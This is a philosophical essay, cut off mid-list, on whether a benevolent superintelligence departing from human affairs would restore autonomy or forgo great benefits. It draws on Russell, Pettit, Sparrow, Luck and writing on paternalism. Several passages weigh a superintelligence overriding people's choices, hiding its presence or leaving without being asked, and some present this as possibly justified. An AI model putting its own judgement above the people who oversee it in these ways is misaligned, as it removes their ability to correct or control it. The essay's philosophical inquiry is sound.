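# Being Left Alone by Greater Minds: Autonomy Regained or Benefits Forgone

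## What being left alone by a greater mind means

Most writing about minds far more capable than any human is about the danger that they will be hostile or badly designed. A smaller body of work is about a mind that wishes people well and could stay to help them, but leaves. Its departure might make people freer, or it might only leave them worse off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, raised the possibility of such a departure in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a December 2025 interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He said that if people cannot flourish alongside superintelligent machines, even machines built perfectly to work out what people want and bring it about, "those machines will actually disappear". When the host, Steven Bartlett, asked why, Russell answered, "Because that's the best thing for us," and added that the machines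 might stay available for a real emergency, such as a giant asteroid about to hit the Earth.

The wording may not be exact, because it comes from a third party's transcript that misspells several names. The idea is certainly Russell's, because he had already published a milder version in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. There he imagined people growing feeble as machines run their civilisation for them, and suggested that the machines might "volunteer to stand back, requiring humanity to exert itself". In the essay people judge such a future undesirable and the machines agree, whereas in the interview the machines leave because leaving is best for people, and Russell did not mention whether anyone had asked them to. The premise, without the disappearance, also appears in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand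 the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), a newspaper interview from the same month, in which Russell wondered whether people could live with safe superintelligence "in a healthy, vigorous way" or would end up purposeless.

Russell's idea of a well-designed machine explains why one built to help people might go away. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) described an assistance game, in which the machine has to act in people's interests but starts out unsure what those interests are, and learns about them from what people do and say. Such a machine defers to people. It changes only those parts of the world that it is sure they want changed, and it lets them switch it off. In the extreme case, if the evidence shows that people do badly whenever the machine is around, it disappears because that is the most helpful thing it can still do.

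The machine should leave only if human lives would go better without it than with it in any role it could take. This is a demanding condition, because the possible roles range from running the whole economy to answering questions one day a week, or only watching the sky for asteroids. If watching for asteroids is better for people than complete absence, the machine should not disappear completely, and Russell's exception allows for this.

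Russell's essay reports a mathematical result that, under certain assumptions about the machine's initial beliefs, a machine that solves an assistance game has nonnegative value to humans. A machine that cannot help can always do nothing, but doing nothing is harmless only if an idle machine leaves people as they would be without it. Someone who knows that a superintelligence is available may never bother to learn medicine. The remark about disappearing machines is convincing only if a machine's presence can do harm in some such way.

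### Four ways of being left alone

A greater mind is one that far exceeds humans in understanding and in the power to act. It could be artificial, alien or an enhanced human. It is benevolent if it cares about people's good for its own sake, even if it doesn't obey them or answer to them. It departs when it stops taking part in human affairs, whether or not it keeps the power to return. "Being left alone" covers at least four importantly different situations.

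| Case | Can the mind still act? | What people believe | Have people come to rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final departure | No, or it never will | It has gone for good | Yes |
| Departure with emergency return | Yes, but only against a catastrophe | It has gone and may come back | Yes |
| Hidden presence | Yes | It has gone, or it never existed | Perhaps |
| Never having intervened | Yes | Perhaps nothing at all | No |

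Russell's example is an emergency return, prompted by an asteroid. In the same conversation, Bartlett imagined a hidden superintelligence, built by an earlier civilisation, that decided not to get involved and became the god to whom people now pray. Whether such a mind has departed depends on what it does. It takes no part in human affairs if it only watches, but if it occasionally influences an election or a love affair, people are wrong to think it has departed.

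A greater mind that leaves for good may be unable to return, or it may only have decided not to. Nobody could tell which while it stays away. But if it can still interfere, people depend on it to keep to its decision, and some philosophers hold that living under a power one does not control is already a kind of unfreedom, which they call domination.

A greater mind that has never intervened differs from the others because it has no help to withdraw. No one has closed a hospital because they were relying on it. If it can be blamed at all, it can only be for failing to start helping, whereas a mind that leaves after long service may also be to blame for the need its service created.

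### Why a mind might go

A mind can leave out of respect, because it thinks people's affairs are theirs to run. It can also leave out of indifference, or because it has something else to do.

Indifference is the most familiar motive in writing about AI. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that the danger from superintelligence comes from indifference rather than malevolence, and cites how humans treat less intelligent species as evidence. It suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the greater mind may be. Bartlett described a version in which nobody gets hurt because the machines find the Earth uninteresting and leave for a better planet, and Russell agreed that they might.

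A benevolent mind, by definition, cannot leave out of indifference, but it could leave to pursue projects of its own. A doctor who gives up a village practice to study volcanoes may still care about the villagers, though it is fair to ask what the doctor owes them. Russell's machines could not leave to pursue their own projects, because their only purpose is to further human interests. They leave because leaving is good for people, which is different from leaving because the decision belongs to people. Unlike a machine moved by respect, they would stay even after people asked them to go, if staying were better for those people.

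The mind's motive for leaving also affects what happens next. A mind that leaves out of respect has reason to give notice, explain itself and perhaps return if asked. An indifferent mind would not bother to check whether an asteroid was going to hit the people it left. If the mind left without a message, people would not know whether its motive was respect or indifference, and so whether it might return if asked. They would need to know that before deciding how many doctors to train.

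### Freedom, interference and benefit

The claim that people are freer once the greater mind has gone can mean at least two things. It can mean that they have more personal autonomy, which is control over one's own life. This requires the ability to form a plan and carry it out, options worth choosing among, and independence from the control of others. It can also mean that they have more collective self-determination, which is a people's control over its own affairs and institutions. People can have one without much of the other. The inhabitants of a mildly governed colony may choose their own jobs, spouses and faiths while officials from abroad set the taxes and declare the wars, so they have a good deal of personal autonomy but no self-determination. The voters of an independent country may decide to bar women from most professions, and then the country governs itself while half its citizens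 lose much of their control over their own lives.

Here, interference means intentionally removing, replacing or penalising one of a person's options. A mind that blocks a road to keep people at home interferes with them, but a landslide that blocks the same road does not, because nobody intended it. A person benefits from something, whether or not it interferes with them, when their life goes better than it would have otherwise.

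Interference, benefit and autonomy don't always go together. A mind that disables a general's missiles interferes with the general and benefits the city they were aimed at. A mind that cures a child of leukaemia interferes with no one and greatly increases the child's autonomy, since the child now has a life to direct. And people can lose autonomy without any interference, if their abilities fade because the mind does everything for them. Even a benevolent mind may not notice this loss. *The Singularity Controversy* warns of a well-meaning superintelligence that is dangerous because it is ignorant of core human values, among them freedom, autonomy and self-expression.

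### Fifty years of care

Much of the dispute depends on the word "otherwise" in the definition of benefit. Suppose that a benevolent mind has cured disease and kept the peace for fifty years, and now announces that it will leave. It treats patients itself and stops wars by disabling weapons before anyone can fire them. Parliaments still sit, and people still choose their work, partners and religion, but no parliament can overrule the mind on medicine or war.

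Whether being left alone is good news depends on the baseline, meaning the situation with which one compares life after the mind leaves. In an invented example that scores health and safety out of 100, life after it leaves rates 60. That is 30 points worse than life under the mind's care (90), 10 points better than life had the mind never existed (50), and 50 points better than life under a harsh ruler (10).

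If a greater mind has been preventing disease and war and then leaves people alone, they fall ill again and some governments rearm. Parliaments also regain control over health and defence, two of the most important subjects they can decide. Personal autonomy could increase or decrease, since citizens can now help to decide on war and peace but may also spend those years in hospital or fighting.

If the mind had never existed, people would have had fifty more years of epidemics and wars, but also fifty years of practice at medicine and diplomacy. Some of its achievements will last after it leaves, such as the eradication of a virus. But if the medical schools closed in the mind's second decade, the score of 60 for life after departure is too high, and people may end up below the 50 they would have reached alone. Fifty years of peace and health also change who meets whom and who has children,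 so most people under fifty would not have been born without the mind. We can still compare the two populations, but we can't say that a particular thirty-year-old would have been better off without the mind, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem.

Comparing the mind's departure with life under a harsh ruler makes departure look very good, but the comparison is suspect because the mind in the example is kind, so its leaving doesn't free people from a tyrant. The baseline is still useful for two reasons. People who could not have stopped the mind from turning cruel may reasonably value being out of its reach. A harsh human ruler may also take over once nobody is disabling the weapons, in which case the score of 10 describes life after departure.

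The baselines also differ in who can still choose them. On the morning of the announcement, the mind can still stay, so life under its care is a real alternative. By then nobody can choose a world in which the mind never existed, but people deciding today whether to build such minds still can, and some want to. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers plans under which AI systems do not end up in charge. He finds them all at least as doomed as plans under which they do, except for not building superintelligent AI in the first place.

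### The two theses

One view of the announcement is that people are getting back something that was theirs. Its defenders argue that deciding one's own affairs is part of a good human life, even if someone else would decide better. People who live under a mind they cannot overrule do not decide their most important affairs, however gentle the mind is. Only its departure would change that, and the defenders think what people regain is worth what they lose. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, puts the complaint well, though her target is the plan to give a benevolent AI control of the future, which its supporters call "handover", rather than a mind that leaves. She fears that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction is no longer ours to decide", and she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or where most of humanity would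 have consented.

The opposing view is that people who are left alone lose something enormous and get little in return. The greater mind could easily prevent deaths that people cannot. Most of those who die would have preferred to live, and death ends their control over their own lives, so defenders of autonomy also have reason to count these deaths as a loss. This view grants that self-government is valuable, but holds that having a say over whether there is a war doesn't make up for suffering the war. Advocates of advanced AI often have benefits on this scale in mind. *If We Succeed* estimates that one of the more modest benefits, raising everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country, would increase the world's yearly output almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years. *Why They Disagree*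 (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records five speakers who hold that superintelligent AI could deal with threats to humanity's survival such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. The essayist Scott Alexander, quoted by Teslo, would go further than accepting help and would prefer to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

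Both camps could accept every fact in the fifty-year example, including that people will govern themselves again and that more of them will die young. Both also compare being left alone with life under the mind's care, since people who had never lived with the mind would have no autonomy to regain. They disagree about how much illness and war self-government is worth, and about whether people could have had it without sending the mind away. On the second question, Russell told Bartlett that he hopes for "some happy medium" in which the machines remain and people use them to build a much better civilisation, though he agreed that one without challenges would be bad for people. If such a medium exists, the condition in his remark is not met, and well-designed machines have no reason to disappear.

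## Whether departure ends domination

The mind in the fifty-year example interferes with governments whenever it disables a weapon. A gentler mind might never interfere with anyone, although it could at any moment. Republican philosophers hold that people who live beside the gentler mind are unfree too. They take their name from ancient Rome rather than any modern party, and Philip Pettit has done the most to develop their view. If they are right, a greater mind can take away people's freedom just by being able to interfere, and people regain it only if the mind's departure removes that ability.

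### The kindly master

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, begins with the Roman slave. A slave with an indulgent master might do as he liked for years, but only with the master's permission, and the Romans thought that was enough to make him unfree. Pettit told the online magazine Persuasion that the Romans used the example of a kindly master to make this point. Modern employees can be in a similar position. An employer who could fire a worker for talking politics may allow it at election time, but the worker then speaks only because the employer is willing.

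Pettit set out three conditions for domination in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies them to superintelligence. One agent dominates another to the extent that

1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other,
2. its power to do so is arbitrary, and
3. the power reaches choices that would otherwise be up to the other.

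An agent that has never interfered may still have the capacity to interfere. Its power is "arbitrary" if the people subject to it don't control it. A greater mind could have excellent reasons for everything it did, and its power would still be arbitrary if people had no means of holding it to those reasons. A power over trivial choices, such as whether to play chess, would hardly matter, but Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and deciding where to live.

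Pettit thinks that governments, which interfere with everybody through taxes and the criminal law, don't have to dominate anybody. Citizens escape domination if they can effectively contest a decision that ignores their interests or ideas. Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, reports an everyday example of Pettit's. A drinker gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to wait a day before returning it when asked. When the friend makes him wait, the friend interferes with him on the drinker's own terms and so doesn't dominate him. A friend who kept the key out of concern for the drinker's health, without having been asked to, would dominate him.

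Nobody can be completely protected from everyone else, so Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People have enough if they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on whether they feel afraid. A defiant slave who stares his master down still fails because he has good reason to be afraid, while a timid citizen can pass even if he cringes before a neighbour who can do nothing to him.

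### Counting open doors

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, gave the rival view its best-known statement in a 1958 essay. He called it negative liberty and described it, in a phrase quoted in Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), as being able to "act unobstructed by others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) compares this to counting how many doors are open to a person. The kindly master's slave is free by that count as long as the master does not interfere. If a greater mind has never interfered with anyone, its departure opens no new doors. Pettit answers, in a line Hamilton also quotes, that freedom requires "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door".

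Berlin contrasted negative liberty with positive liberty, which is about who is in control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, writers sometimes attribute positive liberty to whole peoples, and collective self-determination is one form of it. The voters in the fifty-year example lack collective self-determination in medicine and war, however many options the mind leaves open to them.

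Matthew Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, defines negative liberty more exactly. People are free to do whatever they are able to do. They are unfree to do something if another person's actions, or readiness to act, prevent them from doing what they otherwise could. A man who can't run a mile in under three minutes is not free to do it, but he isn't unfree to do it either, because nobody is stopping him. Likewise, a man who catches a disease after the mind leaves and can no longer walk has lost the freedom to walk, though nobody has made him unfree to do so.

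Kramer says that he and Ian Carter, another defender of negative liberty, have separately shown that their theory already covers what worries republicans. They count the combinations of actions that a person can perform together. Suppose a wife can defy her husband or visit her sister, but he locks her in after any defiance. She can't do both, so his power has reduced her freedom. If he would never lock her in, she can do both and has lost no freedom. Simpson reports that Kramer, Carter and other critics would replace republican freedom with expected non-interference, so that a person's freedom falls as interference becomes more probable. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, describes their measure as the range of bodily movements that nobody physically prevents a person from making.

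Kramer's best-known example, which Simpson describes in a footnote, resembles the case of a greater mind that has departed. A gentle giant, far stronger than all his neighbours, lives as a recluse and spends his days foraging and meditating. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates the neighbours but denies that he makes them any less free.

Suppose that while the mind runs things, it has a 20% chance each year of overriding one of a given person's choices. After it leaves, the chance falls to one in ten thousand, and if it then destroys its own power, the chance falls to zero. For Carter and Kramer, almost the whole gain in freedom comes when the mind leaves, and the destruction of its power adds almost nothing. Pettit agrees that a lower risk of interference is worth having, but he thinks people remain under the mind's power until it destroys that power. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and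 Freedom*, takes a position between the two, that domination lowers the value of people's freedom but not its amount.

Most readers will feel that the slave is much worse off than the giant's neighbours, even if his master is just as gentle. Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit sets out to answer, has a theory that explains the difference. He thinks the real wrong is subordination, or standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Subordination requires an actual relationship in which the stronger party uses or welcomes its power, or the weaker party submits to it. The slave is in such a relationship, unlike the giant's neighbours. So a greater mind could end subordination by leaving, even if it kept all its power, as long as it refused to use or endorse that power and nobody submitted to it. People who kept thanking it for sparing them would still be submitting. But Kolodny applies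 the idea only to natural persons, so they could be subordinated in this way to an enhanced human but not to a machine.

Pettit objects that this makes the remedy too easy. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were her only problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely good-willed and regretting his power, even if the law didn't change. This is a good objection in the case of a husband who comes home every evening, but it has less force in the case of a giant nobody has seen for thirty years.

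### Sparrow's pets and Luck's God

Sparrow begins by quoting Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people are lucky, the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since worked to ensure that superintelligent machines will be friendly. Sparrow thinks they have missed what is wrong with being a pet. A dog can have the run of the house only as long as its owner allows it, and people would be in the same position with a superintelligence, however kind.

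Sparrow considers three ways a machine's friendliness might save people from domination. First, the machine might interfere only when that is good for them, but then it is a benevolent dictator. Second, it might ask people what they want and do it, as Russell proposes. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he argues that a government leaves its citizens free only if they can stop it when it fails to convince them, which ultimately means being able to overthrow it. People could not do that to a superintelligence. Third, the machine might be guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican ideas to their limits, but he still thinks a machine that could "eat" people if it wanted to is their master. Only a machine incapable of wanting to would leave them free. He doubts that people could build one, and he isn't sure it would count as an agent.

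He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should think again about researching AI at all. He doesn't deny that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become pets, but he wants them to see the prospect as a threat.

Sparrow is writing about a mind that stays. His argument is about its power, however, so it applies just as well to one that leaves and can come back. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, brings this out by setting the argument out in steps:

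1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck finds two further premises in Sparrow to support step 3. Premise 5 is that people who do not want to be dominated by anything should not want anything to exist that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. Premise 6 is that a friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.

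Luck then puts God in the machine's place. He takes his idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who describes God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Luck's argument covers even a God who has never intervened in the world and perhaps never will, as long as God could. Each of Sparrow's reasons applies to this God. God's goodness is no more a check than the machine's friendliness, nobody can overthrow God, and nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone whom Sparrow convinces should therefore hope that there is no God. Luck expects this conclusion to surprise republicans. They can accept it without contradicting themselves, so it doesn't refute them, but it does show how much their theory condemns, since the theory counts even a greater mind that has never done anything to anyone as everyone's master.

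Luck himself rejects the first step, at least in its strongest form, and supports this with two imagined futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves and, despite its efforts, sink into extreme decadence. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or soon will. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and people go on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops them. The second future is better, even though the machine dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while a power exists that would interfere only when it was right to do so. He compares this to the power of parents, who must be able to interfere with their children to look after them, though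 he doesn't suggest that adults are like children.

The two futures show that it can be good for someone to be able to stop people from committing an atrocity against others. They don't show the same about overruling people for their own good, which many find insulting even when it works. Luck agrees with Sparrow that people in the second future have less freedom, but disputes that this loss is always bad. He also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

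His example also counts against a departure in which the machine gives up its power for good, because such a machine couldn't have stopped the attack. Someone who wants optimal freedom should therefore prefer a mind that leaves but can return in an emergency, and should be prepared for the possibility that people are the threat it returns to stop.

### What the mind would have to give up

Suppose one greater mind waits behind the Moon with everything it needs to intervene. Another has taken itself apart, but its blueprints are in a library and somebody might rebuild it. Either could one day interfere with people, but Pettit distinguishes an existing agent that can interfere from the mere possibility that such an agent will come to exist. The mind behind the Moon dominates people today, however unlikely it is to act. The dismantled mind dominates no one, and people should worry about it only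 in proportion to the chance that somebody will rebuild it.

The theories therefore disagree most about a mind that leaves and keeps its power.

| What the mind does | Is it interfering? | Is it likely to interfere? | Does it dominate anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves and destroys its power to act | No | No | No |
| Leaves and promises never to act | No | Not if it keeps its promises | Yes |
| Leaves but will return in a catastrophe | Not until then | Only if a catastrophe is likely | Yes, though less if its tools are limited |
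| Stays in secret | It depends what it does | It depends what it wants | Yes, even if nobody knows |
| Has never intervened | No | Probably not | Yes, if it knows that it could |

The last two rows depend on who knows about the power. Pettit thinks that people can be dominated for years without realising it, but that an agent can dominate others only if it is aware of its power. A hidden mind may also be interfering just by hiding, because Pettit counts misrepresenting people's options as interference. People who wrongly believe the mind has gone may spend decades looking for a cure they could have asked it for.

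Distance reduces domination only if it makes interference harder. Simpson, summarising Pettit, lists what makes domination more or less severe, including how easily the powerful party can interfere and how important the affected choices are. If a mind moves to Mars but can still shut down every power station on Earth, people have gained very little. If it is a thousand light years away and can send nothing faster than light, what it decides today can't affect anyone for a thousand years. No one now alive is subject to those decisions, though they might still harm people in the distant future.

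A promise makes a great difference for Carter and Kramer if the mind is likely to keep it, but none for Pettit, who treats moral conviction the same way as kindness. In a passage Simpson quotes, Pettit points out that a person who believes interference is wrong may still choose to interfere, out of weakness or malice, so only an external check is enough. A promise that people could enforce would be such a check, but they can't enforce anything against a mind that outmatches them in everything.

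Self-binding is more promising. Simpson records in a footnote that Pettit accepts a restraint inside the powerful agent if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. A departing mind could irreversibly alter itself so that it couldn't bring itself to return. It could even erase its knowledge that the Earth exists, since an agent can't use a power it doesn't know it has. Sparrow's doubts about fixing a machine's motives are weaker here. He doubts that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence, but a departing mind would impose them on itself. He also fears that a machine with fixed motives would be stuck with a mistaken idea of what people need, which would matter less if the machine never acted on it.

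People would have no way to check any of this, so they might be free of the mind yet fear it for centuries. Pettit can accept that, because his test is whether they have good reason to fear the mind's power, not whether they feel afraid. But much of what makes domination unpleasant, such as guessing at a superior's wishes and trying not to annoy it, would continue until people believed the power was gone.

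The exception for emergencies causes the most trouble. If the mind alone decides what counts as an emergency, its power is as arbitrary as it was before it left. It could give up everything except the equipment for moving asteroids, which would put most everyday choices out of its reach, but it could also use that equipment to push an asteroid towards the Earth. A right of recall, under which the mind could return only when people asked it to, would be closer to the case of the drinker and his key.

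### Whether anyone could be free on these terms

Simpson thinks Pettit has set a standard nobody could meet. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. No one master is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. The slave can do what he likes only because they all allow it, and he would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Simpson concludes that the masters, as a group, dominate him.

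He then describes a man from India's Dalit caste, once called Untouchables, who draws water from a village well that the upper castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. The man is strong, carries a knife and could fight off any one attacker. Suppose that every villager has sincerely rejected the caste system. Now only their convictions stop them from attacking him together. If a master's kindness doesn't make a slave free, the villagers' convictions can't make this man free either. Everyone who lives among other people is in his position, including kings and generals, because some group could always overpower them.

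Republicans can't easily reply that a group has no power until it forms, because they say that citizens keep a government in check by being ready to resist it together. Pettit reports a similar objection from Kolodny. If every other agent in the world turned against you, you couldn't stop them from interfering with you, so you seem to live under their power now.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply with the case of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could successfully attack her together, but each would have to know that the other wanted to, and they would need a plan that both knew about. In a healthy society even asking is risky, so most pairs of would-be attackers never find each other. Lovett and Pettit therefore distinguish people who might become able to act together from people who already could if they wanted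 to. The customers of an all-white café in the American South of the early 20th century belonged to the second group. Each knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer, so they dominated any Black person who came in, even if nobody tried to throw that person out.

Citizens can know that others will back them against an abusive government without sharing any plan to persecute a neighbour. Pettit compares them to drivers, who work together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, which doesn't give them a way to work together to attack cyclists.

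This reply works well for strangers in a park but is less convincing for the three masters, who can easily talk to one another. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters even if they have no plan, because they could so easily make one. They say he has reason to fear the probability of domination, and that republicans have always cared about probability. Even so, the admission brings them closer to Carter and Kramer, since the most important fact about the slave's situation is now a probability.

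The reply does not help people who live within reach of a greater mind. Unlike the strangers in the park, the mind knows what it can do and can plan and act without accomplices.

Simpson would instead drop the demand for external checks and accept that people can be free when only the virtue of others protects them. If he is right, a benevolent mind with strong enough principles doesn't threaten anyone's freedom merely by having power, so there is no domination for its departure to end. On Lovett and Pettit's view, it dominates people for as long as it can return at will. Either way, leaving while it keeps that power doesn't reduce domination, though people gain something if the mind used to interfere and now stops.

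### Who holds power afterwards

A mind that destroys its own power ends only its own domination of others. In the fifty-year example, a small country is safe from its large neighbour because the mind disables the neighbour's missiles. The small country was never free by Pettit's standard, since its safety depended on the mind's will. After the departure, its safety depends on the will of its neighbour, which may want its territory. The same can happen within a country, as it did in some colonies where local strongmen took over from the departing officials. Lovett and Pettit say that societies should aim for as much expected non-domination as they can get. By that measure, replacing one remote and kindly master with many nearby and greedy ones would be a loss.

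Pettit thinks that people would often dominate one another without law, which he considers the only plausible protection. But a government strong enough to enforce the law can also dominate people. To prevent this, he wants citizens to uphold a constitution that lets them emigrate, makes the state treat like cases alike and gives them control over who governs. Independent courts would help to enforce it. The parliaments in the example have kept meeting for fifty years, so some of these institutions will still exist when the mind leaves.

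Citizens may not be ready to resist a bad government once the mind leaves. Lovett and Pettit say that people can resist a government only if they all know that others will support anyone who protests. They say this may fail in a democracy where the government intimidates people, or in one where people are so comfortable, or so placated with handouts and entertainment, that they don't care about politics. Fifty years of excellent care could make people this indifferent, especially if they trusted the mind to step in before any government did something terrible. A coup would therefore have a better chance of succeeding soon after the mind left.

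Life can also go badly when nobody holds power over anybody. The essayist Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction. He gave one of his reasons in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which is about competition that makes everyone worse off. In one of his examples, a lake has a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same reason to switch off, since doing so saves him $300 and costs him only $1, but if they all do it, they all earn nothing again.

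Nobody dominates these farmers in Pettit's sense, because domination requires an agent and no agent is making them pollute the lake. They still can't get the clean water they all want. A government could solve this by making filters compulsory. Countries in an arms race have no government above them, and after the mind leaves, each may rearm because it expects the others to. Treaties sometimes work, just as a shared rule would work for the farmers if somebody could catch those who broke it. Alexander was more pessimistic. He thought competition would eventually wear away everything people value unless a superintelligence that shared their values took charge of the whole system, like a gardener. Someone who accepts this will think people lose more control over their lives than they gain when the mind leaves.

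The same kind of competition could lead people to build a new greater mind. They would know that it was possible, and each country would have reason to fear that another would build one first. The new mind might not be kind. In Pettit's terms, the people left behind would face only a possible new master, but he agrees that a possibility should worry people more as it becomes more probable, and this one could be very probable. The old mind could prevent this by staying, or by watching for such projects and keeping enough power to stop them, but it would then still dominate everyone. If it destroyed its power, it would end its own domination, but no one else could reliably stop people from building a successor.

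In a passage of *Republicanism* that Luck quotes, Pettit wonders whether human beings could manage without such help. He lists what a state would have to do to protect people both from one another and from itself, and worries that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep such a republic going. Sparks and Jayaram, whose work Hamilton summarises, have since argued that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own and apply rules without moods, prejudice or discretion. They add that citizens would need equal influence over them, so that the algorithms didn't simply carry out their makers' will. But a greater mind has a will of its own, and citizens could influence it only as far as it let them.

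Luck suggests that Pettit's instincts here may conflict with Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be only a figure of speech. The remark is weak evidence of what Pettit believes, because Simpson cites the same part of the book for Pettit's argument that a free republic is feasible. But the worry may be justified even if Pettit overcame it. If it is, people who had just driven off a greater mind would be unable to keep one another free, and they could not overthrow any creature that was able to keep them free.

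## Paternalism, and whether leaving can itself be paternalistic

Republicans object to a greater mind even if it never does anything. Most people who dislike being looked after object instead to being overruled for their own good. This is paternalism, which Pettit considers a clear case of domination. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit objects that paternalists act on their own will rather than the will of the people they are helping. A greater mind could be paternalistic on a scale that no parent or government could match, which seems to be a reason for it to leave. But if it leaves because it thinks leaving is good for people, and they want it to stay, it may be overruling them again.

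### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One agent treats another paternalistically, by doing something or by not doing it, if

1. the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
2. the agent does this without the other's consent, and
3. the agent does it only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote the other's good.

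A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets fits the definition if its only purpose is to protect the riders. The second condition can be met even if no one objects. People who don't know what is happening to them neither consent nor refuse, so a mind that secretly steers them for their own benefit can be paternalistic.

The third condition excludes much of what the mind does in the fifty-year example. The mind disables weapons to protect the people they would hit, and it overrules nobody when it treats patients who want treatment. It would be paternalistic if it treated patients who had refused, or took away patients' wine.

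Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to pin down. In one of his examples, a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin doesn't think the father has interfered with the child's liberty or, on most views, autonomy. The example is relevant to departure because a mind that leaves also withholds something without forcing anyone to do anything.

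The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard. Soft paternalists would stop people from harming themselves only if the act is substantially nonvoluntary, or for just long enough to find out whether it is. The usual example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no way to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back, find out whether he knew the bridge was unsafe, and let him go if he did. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even if he knew. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism. Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg thought a harm someone voluntarily accepts is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition.

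It isn't obvious how much a greater mind could do as a soft paternalist. It could explain the danger to the man in a few seconds, in any language, and would then have to let him pass. But Sarah Conly points out in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that nobody has a neutral account of what it takes to be informed. Some people defend helmet laws on the ground that motorcyclists may know the figures on head injuries and still fail to imagine life after one. Compared with a mind that can foresee nearly every consequence, everyone is badly informed. If the mind counted a choice as voluntary only when the person understood the risks as well as it did, it could block almost anything and still call itself a soft paternalist. Feinberg's distinction protects people only if ordinary adults can meet the standard for a voluntary choice.

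### When the helper really does know better

Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, discusses three kinds of argument against paternalism, based on people's own judgement, their autonomy and their moral status. A greater mind weakens the argument from judgement most. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an earlier essay with the same title as his encyclopedia entry, finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good, largely because people know their own interests best. The second is that free choice is valuable in itself. Dworkin thinks the first can establish only a presumption against interfering, which gives way when there is good evidence that the helper knows better.

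Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, thinks it obvious that people often choose badly, and that a wise, well-informed and well-meaning older sibling could choose better for almost all of them. He is more cautious about governments because the people who work in them are not like that sibling. A cafeteria manager who hides the chocolate cake behind the fruit knows that fruit is usually better for people, but not that Mortimer has just lost his job and really needs the cake. A greater mind would know about Mortimer, and could make the cake easy for him to see while still showing everyone else the fruit.

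Hausman also warns that governments may misuse the power paternalism gives them, and that people shielded from their mistakes may become less able to manage their own lives. A wise helper would consider these risks, along with Mill's idea that the best way for people to live is best partly because it is their own. It might then interfere very little, but it would still decide how much.

The argument from autonomy also allows exceptions. Mill would have stopped people from selling themselves into slavery, because the sale would end their freedom to make any later choice. The philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks the argument therefore permits too much paternalism. Sládeček replies that it permits only weak, strictly limited interventions. A mind that could foresee how choosing a career at twenty would narrow someone's options at fifty would find it harder to stay within that limit.

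Quong's own objection is about moral status, and he thinks that paternalism demotes the people it is meant to help. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. A paternalist makes a negative judgement about someone's rationality, willpower or control of their emotions.
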